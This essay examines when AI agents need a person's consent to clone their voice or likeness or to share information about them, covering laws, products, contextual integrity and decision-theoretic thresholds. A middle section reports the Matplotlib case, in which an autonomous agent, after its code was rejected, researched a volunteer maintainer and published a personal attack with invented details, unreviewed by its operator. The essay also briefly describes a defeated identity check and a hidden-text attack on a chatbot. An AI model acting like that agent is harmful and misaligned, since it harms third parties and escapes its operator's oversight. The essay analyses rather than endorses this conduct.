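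The same version combines the strictest test of permission with one of the most lenient standards of fault. Someone who publishes an unauthorized replica would be liable only if they knew that it was an unauthorized replica or wilfully avoided knowing. That leniency makes sense for a law that also has to cover strangers who repost a clip. An agent about to make a replica knows what it is making, so it can follow the permission test without needing the leniency.

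*Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 version of the bill on 18 June. The bill would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

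Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to copyright law. It would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of anyone's body, face or voice without that person's consent, and would last for 50 years after the person's death. Like the main right in the American bill, it concerns what people make public, so an agent could generate Daniel's voice for Maya's private amusement without breaking such a rule. The strict view can go further and require Daniel's permission before the agent clones his voice.

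### Products that check before they generate

OpenAI built a check of this kind into Sora, a video app launched in September 2025. Anyone who wanted to appear in generated videos first recorded a short clip of themselves turning their head and reading out numbers. The recording gave the system a likeness to copy and was also evidence that a live person had agreed. That person then chose who could use the likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could later withdraw access and delete videos that included them, even those made by other users.

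The feature handled identity and withdrawal better than scope. Someone who opened their likeness to everyone had agreed to videos they couldn't foresee, and might hate some of them. OpenAI soon let people add written restrictions, such as a ban on putting them in political videos.

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it defeated Sora's identity check within 24 hours of the launch, using public footage of well-known people. The app also allowed videos of dead historical figures, which didn't require passing the check. After users made demeaning clips of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. It said representatives of other recently deceased people could also ask for them to be excluded, but it didn't require the representatives' permission first. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, so the feature had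 only a short trial.

Voice-cloning services vary more. Microsoft requires the speaker to record a statement that gives their name and acknowledges that a company will make a synthetic version of their voice. It then compares that recording with the samples used for the clone. But Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical safeguard against cloning someone without their consent. Typically the user only had to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. A ticked box is the same kind of evidence as Maya's remark, but less informative.

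### Permission that is missing or stretched

Two American lawsuits from 2026 show different ways in which permission can fail. Both consist so far of allegations.

The basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision on 17 November over its betting research app, Bron, which shares his nickname. His complaint, described in Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), alleges that the company advertised the app with an AI-generated figure that sat in a locker room scrolling through bets on NBA players. The figure had James's voice and tattoos and wore his number. His lawyers say this falsely suggested that he endorsed the app and that he considers betting on NBA games, which the league's rules forbid him to do. They also accuse the founders of seeking controversy for publicity, expecting the publicity to be worth the legal consequences.

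If the allegations are true, there was no permission of any kind. An agent following the strict rule would have asked for a licence from James and stopped when nobody could produce one. An agent following a weaker standard should have stopped too, because his endorsements generally cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the complaint, and a new start-up is unlikely to have paid that.

The aftermath is a better argument for asking first. James's lawyers sent a letter on 5 November, and PlayVision took the advertisement off its accounts. By then it had about a million views, and copies that other people had posted were still online when he sued. A rule that requires stopping only after an objection would have done little for him, even though he has lawyers who can act within days.

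The second case is harder because the person had given permission, but for something else. According to Casady's *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* (2026), Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer with 400,000 followers, had been a paid ambassador for the underwear brand EBY since May 2024. She sued the company on 9 June, alleging that it used AI to alter a video of her so that her breasts appeared to show through a sheer bra, and posted it without her approval. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) explains that EBY could publish through her own Instagram account, an arrangement known as whitelisting. Her followers therefore saw the video as something she had posted herself.

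An agent working for EBY could have found a signed contract, a history of payments and access to her account, and concluded that she had agreed. If her allegations are true, none of that covered an altered, partly nude video. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026) describes a similar dispute, in which the fashion model Francheska Pujols alleges that the retailer Rainbow USA had a licence for specified photographs and videos of her and exceeded it by making AI-generated images.

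Requiring express permission therefore achieves little unless the permission describes the act. For a synthetic likeness, the person should know at least that AI will generate it, what they will appear to do or say, and who will see it. An agent that has only a general contract should treat it as agreement to a different act, as Maya's agent should treat Daniel's newsletter message.

### Forged, pressured and withdrawn permission

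One objection to the strict rule is that an express statement is easy to fake. Maya could type an email in Daniel's name, and a voice clone made with one product could read out the consent statement that another product requires. The agent would have to judge whether a message is genuine instead of what Daniel wants, and AI is making that harder. But a dishonest user would still have to forge Daniel's permission instead of just saying "he's fine with it." The agent can also write to an address it already knows is Daniel's and wait for a reply, which is much harder to fake than a screenshot.

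Pressure is harder to deal with because a pressured statement does come from the right person. Bolinger's account covers the clearest cases. If someone threatens you to make you say yes, your "yes" is weak evidence of what you want, and you couldn't reasonably have avoided saying it. She adds that when one person has enough power over another, the weaker one may be unable to communicate consent to them at all. European data protection regulators similarly doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely.

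If Maya is Daniel's manager, a signed form could therefore be worse evidence of his consent than a remark he made to a friend. Making it easy for him to refuse is more promising. The agent could ask Daniel privately, offer a version with no cloned voice as the default, and tell Maya only which version to use. She could still guess why, but he wouldn't have to refuse her directly.

People can also withdraw permission after publication. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but doing so doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Bolinger similarly holds that people can revoke consent for the future. But withdrawing consent doesn't remove copies that others have saved, as the reposts of the Bron advertisement illustrate. A strict rule reduces this problem if the agent shows the person the finished work before posting anything. Daniel might like the idea of a cloned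 voice but change his mind when he hears it.

### People who can't answer and people who would refuse

The dead can't give permission, so the strict rule, taken literally, would forbid a widow from having an agent recreate her husband's voice for a recording only she will hear, unless he agreed to it while he was alive. It would also forbid a museum from having an agent portray a medieval king.

When someone has died, lawmakers usually let the heirs decide for a limited period. This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives up the requirement that the person give permission themselves. Heirs may know what the dead person would have wanted, or they may mainly want the licence fee. Relatives also have an interest of their own. In 2025, Zelda Williams publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. For the recently dead, an agent could require permission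 from close family to protect the family, without treating it as the dead person's consent.

With satire and news, the subject can answer but would often say no. A politician who could veto every unflattering imitation would have considerable power over public debate. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act and the Danish proposal both make exceptions for satire and parody, and the American bill also exempts news reporting and documentaries.

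These exceptions are necessary, but they make the strict rule less simple. A realistic clip of a minister announcing a tax that doesn't exist may be a joke on a comedy page and a deception anywhere else, so an agent has to judge how viewers will understand it. It can avoid many hard cases by making the imitation obvious, for example by using a cartoon or a voice that nobody would mistake for the real one. This limits satirists very little but makes the imitation much less useful to fraudsters, who need people to believe it's real.

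### Harmless mentions and a narrower rule

The strongest objection to a general rule is that people mention each other so often. An agent that writes meeting minutes, plans a birthday dinner or drafts a complaint about a builder uses facts about people who never agreed to it. If it needed express permission each time, it could hardly work at all, and the people it asked would be burdened too. Someone who got twenty consent requests a week would soon approve them without reading them, so their express permission would be almost no evidence that they consented.

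Defenders of the strict view can reply by limiting it to realistic likenesses, cloned voices and intimate content. These categories share important features, so the list is more than a collection of things that have recently caused scandals.

A convincing clone makes someone appear to say or do what they never did, and viewers tend to believe it. An apology can't undo the exposure caused by an intimate image. In both cases, a mistake mostly harms the person depicted. An agent can also easily tell when it is generating a voice or a face, and therefore when the rule applies.

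The narrower rule would still prevent a surprise video that clones the recipient's voice, even if he would have loved it and everyone who knows him is sure of that. This seems acceptable, because his colleagues can record their own voices and keep the surprise. The same restriction wouldn't be worthwhile for a birthday card, which the narrower rule doesn't cover.

The rule also does not cover some serious harms. A true statement about someone's health involves no synthetic likeness, and neither does a genuine photograph moved from a private folder to a public page. An agent that followed only this rule could protect a person's voice and still publish their medical history. The rule works best as an addition to a more general standard of care, for a few acts where that standard leaves too much to the agent's judgment.

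### Daniel's own answer

Under the strict rule, Maya's agent must not clone Daniel's voice until he has agreed to it himself. His newsletter message is his own statement, but it concerns a different act. Maya's "he's fine with it" and her account of their lunch are her statements, so they don't count as his permission.

The agent can offer to write to Daniel if Maya is willing to give up the surprise. It should tell him that the voice will be synthetic, what it will say, and that anyone will be able to watch the video on the firm's public page. If he agrees, the agent can make the clone, preferably letting him hear it before posting the video. An original email from him that already covers those points would also be enough, but text Maya pastes into the chat would not. If he refuses or doesn't answer, or if Maya wants to keep the surprise, the agent should make the video without the clone.

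The narrower rule doesn't determine whether the agent may put the team's photographs on the public page or mention Daniel's medical leave.

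## Judging by context instead of consent

On another view, the agent should decide whether to publish the team's photographs or mention Daniel's medical leave by asking whether doing so fits the setting in which people shared the information. This view holds that consent is often the wrong test. For example, a reporter may write about a minister who objects to the story, but a manager should not tell clients about an employee's illness, even if the whole office knows about it.

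### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this idea contextual integrity. She introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Settings such as hospitals, schools, workplaces and friendships each have norms about who may tell what to whom. Someone violates another person's privacy when they pass on information in a way that breaks those norms. It can therefore be wrong to share a fact in one setting even if it is common knowledge in another.

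Nissenbaum describes any movement of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person it is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. A transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, for example in confidence, in return for something, or because the law requires it. Researchers have since used these parameters to build tests for language models. The table applies the parameters to the note about Daniel's leave.

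| Parameter | In the team's folder | In the public video |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Daniel, or whoever arranged cover for him | The agent, acting for Maya |
| Recipient | The team | Anyone who opens the firm's page |
| Data subject | Daniel | Daniel |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | Colleagues may know so that they can plan around his absence | Anyone may know, as part of a friendly farewell |

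Mentioning the leave would change the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, so it would break the norm under which the note reached the folder. The agent can work this out without knowing what Daniel wants. He might not mind, but nobody put the note there on the understanding that strangers would read it.

Consent is one of many transmission principles. A doctor may share a patient's symptoms with a specialist without asking permission each time, because this is normal medical practice, but may not share them with the patient's employer.

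Nissenbaum treats breaking an established norm as a strong but not always decisive reason against doing something. A new practice can be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. If Daniel collapsed at his desk and couldn't consent, an agent would be right to tell the ambulance crew about his condition, but making a farewell video more touching wouldn't justify disclosing it.

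The photographs are harder to judge. If Maya's firm regularly posts pictures of staff events and its employees know this, the agent can post a few ordinary group shots without asking everyone in the background for permission. That norm doesn't cover a picture of Daniel asleep at the Christmas party.

### The limits of consent in privacy law

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that privacy law relies too heavily on consent. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) points out that people seldom read privacy notices, often misunderstand the ones they do read, and know too little to foresee the consequences. Clearer notices would solve only part of the problem, because too many organizations hold data about each person for anyone to manage them all one by one. Harm also often comes from combining pieces of information that were harmless separately, and nobody can weigh that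 harm when they agree to reveal one piece. AI agents make this worse because they can collect scattered facts about someone in minutes.

In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove calls most consent in privacy law a fiction. He would let such consent authorize only limited uses of data, and would add duties that apply regardless of what the person agreed to. For example, an organization would have to respect people's reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

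Solove's criticism is strongest against the boxes that companies ask customers to tick. It is weaker when a colleague plays Daniel a sample of the clone and asks whether he likes it, because Daniel can understand that question and picture the result.

Consent is only one of six grounds for using personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organization can instead rely on "legitimate interests" if it meets three conditions.

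1. It, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the use.
2. The use is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the person concerned don't outweigh it. What that person could reasonably expect matters here.

The person can object later, and the organization must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

Maya's firm could probably justify ordinary farewell photographs on this ground, but not a mention of the leave, because health data needs a further justification, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar disclosure in 2003, under the law that preceded the GDPR. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had made web pages about her fellow workers without asking them, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that this was health data, and that the exemption for purely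 personal activities didn't cover a page anyone could read. Lindqvist had meant the pages to be mildly humorous, and took them down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them.

The GDPR also requires member states to make exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work where they are necessary for free expression. Otherwise, the subject of an investigation could use data protection law to stop it. The journalism exemption isn't only for professionals. In 2019 the Court accepted that it might cover a man who filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube, if his sole purpose was to inform the public. The Court added that not everything people post online is journalism.

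### The Matplotlib case

Yao cites a February 2026 attack on a software maintainer. The case is a good test of judging by context because critics don't need their subjects' consent, yet something clearly went wrong.

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who review changes to it. On 10 February, an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed replacing one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one in three places. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on the internet. Its proposal, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cited benchmarks from the project's task description that showed speed gains of 24 and 36 percent.

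Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib required a human who understood any new code to take part in submitting it. He had also reserved the task for beginners, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. He had found the improvement, measured it and described the solution himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He wanted a new contributor to learn from the task, and an agent would gain nothing lasting from it. The project's developers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including.

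The agent responded by investigating him. It looked up his account and his past work on Matplotlib and found at least seven accepted changes that improved performance, according to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own report of the episode. It also searched the internet for personal information about him. It then published a post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it from the closed proposal.

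According to Shambaugh's first post, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and speculated that he was insecure, felt threatened and was protecting his "fiefdom". It presented invented details as fact, left out relevant context, and used what it had found about his life to argue that he was "better than this".

### What the operator disclosed

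The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In the fourth post of his series, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's personality file. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often so the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

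The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. In one line of the statement, the operator wrote that they did tell the agent how to respond, though the surrounding lines suggest that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running for another six days.

According to its personality file, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let humans or AI intimidate it. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private things, and "everything else is fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to defeat a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

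Some observers doubted that the agent had acted alone. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post unprompted, but noted that its owner could easily have prompted it. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without human direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

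### What was retracted and what stayed up

The agent published an apology dated 11 February, the same date as the attack. In the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent calls its response "personal and unfair" and says it should have asked for clarification, but it doesn't correct any particular claim. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that the attack was later removed, but after the operator came forward, Shambaugh wrote that it had stayed up after the apology. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's own apology, which was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

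The only full retraction came from the news site Ars Technica. On 13 February it published an article about the affair that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written or spoken. It withdrew the article two days later and admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars Technica could write about Shambaugh without his permission, but it had to make sure that his quotations were real.

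### What was wrong with the agent's post

A consent rule explains this case poorly. Shambaugh would presumably have refused permission for the post, but he might also have refused it for a fair, well-researched criticism of Matplotlib's policy, which the agent would have been entitled to publish. The post must have been wrong for some other reason, and each of the four most plausible reasons would have required the agent to check something different.

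**Accuracy.** The agent should have traced every factual claim to a source and removed the ones it couldn't support. That would have eliminated the invented details and most of the speculation about Shambaugh's insecurity, since a list of accepted code changes isn't evidence of how someone feels. But accuracy alone wouldn't have been enough, because the post would still have been a personal attack without the untrue parts. Shambaugh told the *Actuarial Review* that he didn't consider the post libellous because those parts weren't seriously defaming (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*).

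**Fairness.** A fair critic looks for the other side's reasons and includes them. The agent should have read the project's policy on AI contributions, asked Shambaugh why he had reserved the task for beginners, and reported his answer. It should also have credited Shambaugh with finding the improvement. To shame him as a hypocrite for rejecting it, the agent compared his accepted 25 percent speed gain with what it called its own 36 percent gain, but the 36 percent figure matches the benchmark Shambaugh had included in the task description.

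Fairness also applies to the overall impression a text gives of a person. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research, argues that the law protecting personality covers a person's whole public image as well as single statements. A series of true facts can still misrepresent someone. To check for this, an agent would have to reread its finished draft and ask whether someone who knew Shambaugh's work would recognize him in it.

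**Purpose.** The agent used research into a volunteer's life as pressure to get its code accepted. In its own account, it described this under the heading "Counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. Dissatisfied customers and campaigning journalists also try to change people's decisions, and that isn't wrong in itself. The test is whether the personal material supports the argument or only makes resistance more painful.

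Whether or not European law applied to anyone involved, it is useful to borrow the GDPR's necessity condition and ask whether the criticism needs the information. Shambaugh's accepted changes were somewhat relevant to a complaint about unequal treatment, but what the agent found about him elsewhere on the internet was irrelevant.

**Lack of review.** The operator says that nobody read the post before the agent published it. Yao's Reasonable Agent standard would have required the agent to get approval first, and a sensible operator would probably have refused. But Shambaugh sees a 20 percent chance that a human did direct or approve the post, and if so, that involvement did not make it any better. Review can catch the other faults, and it also makes an identifiable person responsible for the text. In this case, Shambaugh would have needed subpoenas to find out who ran the agent.

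Purpose and fairness explain most of what was wrong with the post. By those standards, it would still have been wrong if every sentence were true and a human had approved it, but the agent could have published a sharp criticism of the policy. An agent that judged its draft this way would have kept the argument that reviewers should assess code on its merits, added the project's reasons for its rule, and dropped the research into Shambaugh's life and motives, and it might not have needed to name him.

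Contextual integrity explains only part of this. Shambaugh's record of contributions was already public, so publishing it didn't bring it to a new kind of recipient. The transmission principle did change, because a record that people keep so they can work together became material for a personal attack. The operator's rule against leaking private things didn't cover this, and neither does any rule that treats public information as free for every use. But contextual integrity is about how information moves, so it barely applies to invented details or unsupported claims about someone's motives. For those, the agent needs the ordinary standards of honest criticism.

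The legal standards of fault still apply on this view, but to facts other than consent. An agent can know that its portrait of someone is unfair, go ahead despite a serious risk that it is unfair, or fail to notice what a careful writer would have noticed. The Matplotlib agent was at least negligent, since it said in its apology that it should do better at reading project policies.

### The names ChatGPT would not say

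In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped and displayed an error when asked to write the name "David Mayer". The same happened with other names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had previously produced false accusations about both men, including that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon restored the name.

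For Hood and Turley, OpenAI's block looks like a crude version of the remedy Volokh recommends, in which a company blocks a specific false statement after a complaint. OpenAI was not applying a consent rule, but the block shows what happens when a system treats the mention of a person as the problem. Many people are called David Mayer or Brian Hood, and a teacher with a pupil of either name couldn't get help with a class list. No one could get a summary of Hood's record as mayor or his part in exposing the bribery. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that someone could cut off another person's conversation by hiding "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image.

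That was the result of blocking only a handful of names. An agent that needed consent for every mention would have to treat nearly everyone in the world this way until they agreed. An accuracy check would have been harder to build than a list of names, but it would have dealt with the false accusations without blocking all mention of the people accused.

### Contested, missing and convenient norms

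Judging by context works only if the setting has norms that people accept, and people often disagree about norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts on the risks of AI agents. The paper points out that an agent may work across countries, cultures and organizations with conflicting assumptions about fairness and acceptable risk, and it calls for agents to state which idea of fairness they are using.

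Readers of the Matplotlib dispute disagreed too. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. He noticed that these usually came from people who had followed a link straight to the agent's post and hadn't read his account or the full discussion. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about the facts.

New settings may have no norms. OpenClaw had been out for about two weeks, and no community had worked out how an agent should behave when someone turns down its code. A defender of this view can reply that the agent should follow the norms of the most similar established setting. That works well here, because Matplotlib already had a code of conduct for its human contributors. According to NDTV, Shambaugh said that a personal attack over a closed proposal would normally get someone banned.

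Borrowing norms from a familiar case is less reliable for a voice clone, because the answer depends on which comparison the agent chooses. The clone might resemble a colleague's affectionate impression at a leaving party, which most people would accept, or a forged recording, which they wouldn't.

Bystanders also have no say in which norms govern them. Maya's firm may have always posted staff photographs because the employees like it, or because none of them dared to complain to the managing director. Nissenbaum's theory allows for criticism of unjust norms, but in practice the critic would be the agent or its developer, and neither answers to Daniel. A test of consent at least lets him speak for himself. Giving him an easy way to object, as the GDPR does, would give him back some of that say, though usually only after publication.

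The most worrying objection is that an agent can use context as an excuse. The Matplotlib agent appealed to a norm of open-source software that many programmers believe in, that code should be judged by its quality and not by who contributed it. From this it concluded that Shambaugh's "bad behavior" deserved a permanent public record. A language model can produce a fluent argument like this for almost anything its task seems to require, whereas it is much harder to argue that Daniel has said yes when he hasn't.

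Developers can reduce this danger by settling common cases in advance. For example, they could forbid an agent to research the private life of anyone who has turned down its work. They could also require it to treat real doubt about a norm as a reason to use less information or share it with fewer people. The hardest cases arise when the agent has a personal dispute with the third party or needs something from them, because it then has the most to gain from interpreting the norms in its own favor. A human should decide whether to publish in these cases.

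### The acts that still need consent

Consent still matters when an agent judges by context, because in some settings the norm is that the person concerned decides whether to share something. Intimate images are the clearest example. The same norm applies to things people confide to a friend or a doctor, and to most facts about their health when someone wants to share those facts beyond the people who need to know.

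A person can also consent to something that goes against the usual norm. Daniel might be happy for the video to mention his leave so he can thank the colleagues who covered for him. The agent couldn't infer that from workplace norms, and only Daniel can give permission.

The five parameters hardly apply to a cloned voice, because it passes on no existing information about Daniel. It needs consent for a different reason, which is that almost every setting leaves the choice of words to the speaker.

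Maya's agent therefore needs Daniel's agreement for the clone and for any mention of his leave. It can follow the firm's usual practice when choosing the photographs. If it can't find out that practice, it should put the photographs on a page that only the team can open, since the team could already see them in the folder.

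## How much evidence is enough

People who agree that cloning Daniel's voice requires his consent can still disagree about how sure Maya's agent must be that he has given it. On the permissive view, the agent may go ahead when it is 40 percent sure, while on the strict view it must stop even at 95 percent if its only evidence is Maya's account. Simple decision theory makes this disagreement more precise, because every consent threshold implies a judgment about how bad a mistake would be. The probabilities, benefits and harms that follow are illustrative.

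### Ranking the evidence

An agent needs to know what it is estimating before it can weigh the evidence. The philosopher Julia Stubbs, writing about sex, proposes that a reasonable belief in consent is a justified belief that the other person would say yes if asked, here and now, about a particular further act. For Maya's agent, the question would be whether Daniel would say yes this afternoon to a synthetic voice on a public page. Asking this makes the agent less likely to treat his goodwill towards Maya, or an old yes to something else, as an answer. It is a separate question whether a likely yes is enough when he hasn't given one, and Simons thinks it isn't when asking is feasible.

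Evidence of consent is strong when it is much more likely to appear if the person consents than if they don't. Suppose users say "he's fine with it" in 90 percent of cases where the person consents and 30 percent of cases where he doesn't. The remark is then three times as likely with consent as without it, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally likely either way. The table gives rough ratios for a request like Maya's.

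| Evidence | What weakens it | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Daniel may not know about the video | 1 |
| A public profile | He made it for other purposes | 1.1 |
| The user's bare word | Maya wants the video, and may have asked him about something vaguer | 3 |
| Recent permission for a similar use | It may not extend to this use | 5 |
| A message from the person | Somebody may have forged it | 40 |
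| A verified message from the person | He may have felt unable to refuse, or changed his mind | 800 |

Daniel's silence would be weak evidence of consent if Maya had sent him a preview last week and invited objections, but otherwise it is no evidence. A public profile is barely better evidence. If he hosts a podcast, he evidently doesn't mind strangers hearing his voice, but that tells us very little about whether he minds someone using it to say things he never said.

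Maya's word is weaker evidence when she has a stake in the answer. If she has promised the video by five o'clock, she might say he's fine with it in 60 percent of the cases where he isn't, which would lower the ratio from 3 to 1.5. Specific details raise the ratio again, since few people who never asked would invent a lunch, a sample and a laugh. A more serious problem is that once users discover that a certain sentence makes the agent go ahead, they will type it every time, and it will stop being evidence. Bolinger likewise argues that false signals of any kind add noise, which weakens the signal for everyone.

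Some philosophers doubt that someone else's report of consent can ever be enough for the most serious acts, and Dougherty and Lackey hold this view about sex. *Proper address and epistemic conditions for acting on sexual consent* agrees that it would be wrong to proceed in the case behind their view, but argues that the defect is in the consent itself, so a special rule about first-hand evidence draws the line in the wrong place. As the title suggests, one possible defect is that the person never addressed their consent to whoever is relying on it. If that is right, what Daniel told Maya could cover an agent working for her, but a remark he made to a friend in another department could not, however reliably the agent learned of it.

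Permission for a similar use is weaker evidence the older it is and the more the new use differs from the old one. A message from last week allowing a cloned voice in an internal video would be good evidence, because only the audience has changed. Daniel's year-old message about a newsletter is much weaker, and a detailed account from Maya would be stronger evidence than that message.

An agent has to interpret even Daniel's own statement. Bolinger argues that fewer behaviours can communicate consent in a larger and more varied community, because fewer mean the same thing to everyone. Daniel's team may all understand a thumbs-up in their chat as a yes, but an agent that serves thousands of firms can't assume that and should look for plain words.

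Verification establishes who sent a message, but not whether they sent it freely. Suppose Maya is Daniel's manager, and four in five employees who were willing would say yes, but so would three in ten who disliked the idea. The likelihood ratio for a perfectly verified yes then falls from 800 to less than 3, so it is slightly weaker evidence than a bare remark from a colleague with nothing to gain.

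### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that Daniel consents to the clone. If he does, posting the video brings a benefit B. If he doesn't, posting it does harm H. Leaving the clone out counts as zero. The expected value of posting is then

pB − (1 − p)H

and this is positive when p is greater than H/(H + B), which is the consent threshold. If B is 1 and H is 9, so that an unwanted clone is nine times as bad as a welcome one is good, the threshold is 0.9. An agent that is 85 percent sure should not post, because it expects a benefit of 0.85 and a harm of 1.35.

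The same rule is often easier to use as odds. The agent should post only if the odds that Daniel consents are better than H to B, or 9 to 1 in this example.

The threshold rises if the agent has a good alternative. Suppose it could make a version without the clone that Daniel would certainly welcome, and that this version is worth 0.6. The full video's expected value must now exceed 0.6 instead of zero, which raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.96. An agent that can only post or refuse will therefore risk posting the full video in some cases where an agent that can edit it would remove the clone.

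### When asking is better than guessing

Suppose that the agent can ask Daniel, that he will answer honestly, and that asking reduces the value of the outcome by c. If he says yes, the agent posts the video, and otherwise it leaves the clone out. Asking is worth pB − c. It is better than doing nothing if c is less than pB, and better than posting straight away if c is less than (1 − p)H. The agent should ask if c is below both amounts. With B at 1 and H at 9, this gives the following limits.

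- **At p = 0.5**, asking is best if it costs less than 0.5. The agent wouldn't have posted anyway, so the point of asking is to find out whether it can.
- **At p = 0.95**, asking is best if it costs less than 0.45. The agent would otherwise have posted, and the question removes a 5 percent chance of a harm of 9.
- **At p = 0.99**, the limit falls to 0.09, and most questions would be a waste of Daniel's time.

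Asking is most valuable at the threshold, p = 0.9, where the agent has no better reason to post than to refrain. An answer there is worth up to 0.9 to the agent. An agent that asks only when it is "very unsure" will miss these cases.

For an agent that is about to post, this is the rule American courts call the Hand formula, from a 1947 judgment about a barge. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Here the precaution is asking a question, c is the burden of asking, and (1 − p)H is the expected harm.

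The downside of asking, c, includes Maya's time, the delay, the spoiled surprise and anything the question reveals. If other agents send Daniel so many questions that he approves them without reading them, his answers are no longer reliable, and the calculation above overstates the value of asking him.

### Updating on Maya's word

Suppose the agent starts with a 0.6 probability that Daniel agrees, or odds of 1.5 to 1, based on the friendly occasion and what it found in the folder. Maya's remark has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.82. This is below the 0.9 threshold, so the agent should not post the clone based on her remark. Asking Daniel is worth up to 0.82, so the agent should ask him unless doing so would be unusually burdensome.

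Then a message arrives from Daniel himself, agreeing to the clone on the public page. Suppose the chance of getting such a message is 0.8 if he consents and 0.02 if he doesn't, where the second figure allows for forgery and misunderstanding. The message is then 40 times as likely if he consents, so the odds of consent rise to 180 to 1, a probability of about 0.99, and the agent can post. Asking another question would now be worth only about 0.05.

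Multiplying the odds like this assumes that errors in the two pieces of evidence are independent. They aren't independent if Maya pasted the message into the chat, because a user who would lie about Daniel's agreement might also fake an email from him. The agent should then treat her remark and the message as a single piece of evidence from Maya.

Whether the evidence is enough depends on H. The next table keeps B at 1 and lists the weakest evidence from this example that would pass each threshold. The last row adds verification to Daniel's message, at the ratio of 800 given earlier.

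| Harm H | Threshold | Weakest sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | What the agent found in the folder (0.6) |
| 4 | 0.8 | Maya's remark as well (0.82) |
| 9 | 0.9 | A message from Daniel as well (0.99) |
| 99 | 0.99 | A message from Daniel as well (0.994) |
| 999 | 0.999 | A verified message from Daniel (0.9997) |

The agent can usually decide without knowing H exactly. If its developers can only say that an unwanted clone is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a welcome one is good, the threshold lies between 0.83 and 0.95. Maya's remark is too weak to meet even the lowest threshold in that range, and Daniel's message is strong enough to meet the highest.

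Errors in p are more dangerous. Suppose that when an agent reports 95 percent, the person has agreed only 85 percent of the time. If H is 9, acting will then do more harm than good on average, even though the agent calculates that the expected benefit comfortably exceeds the expected harm.

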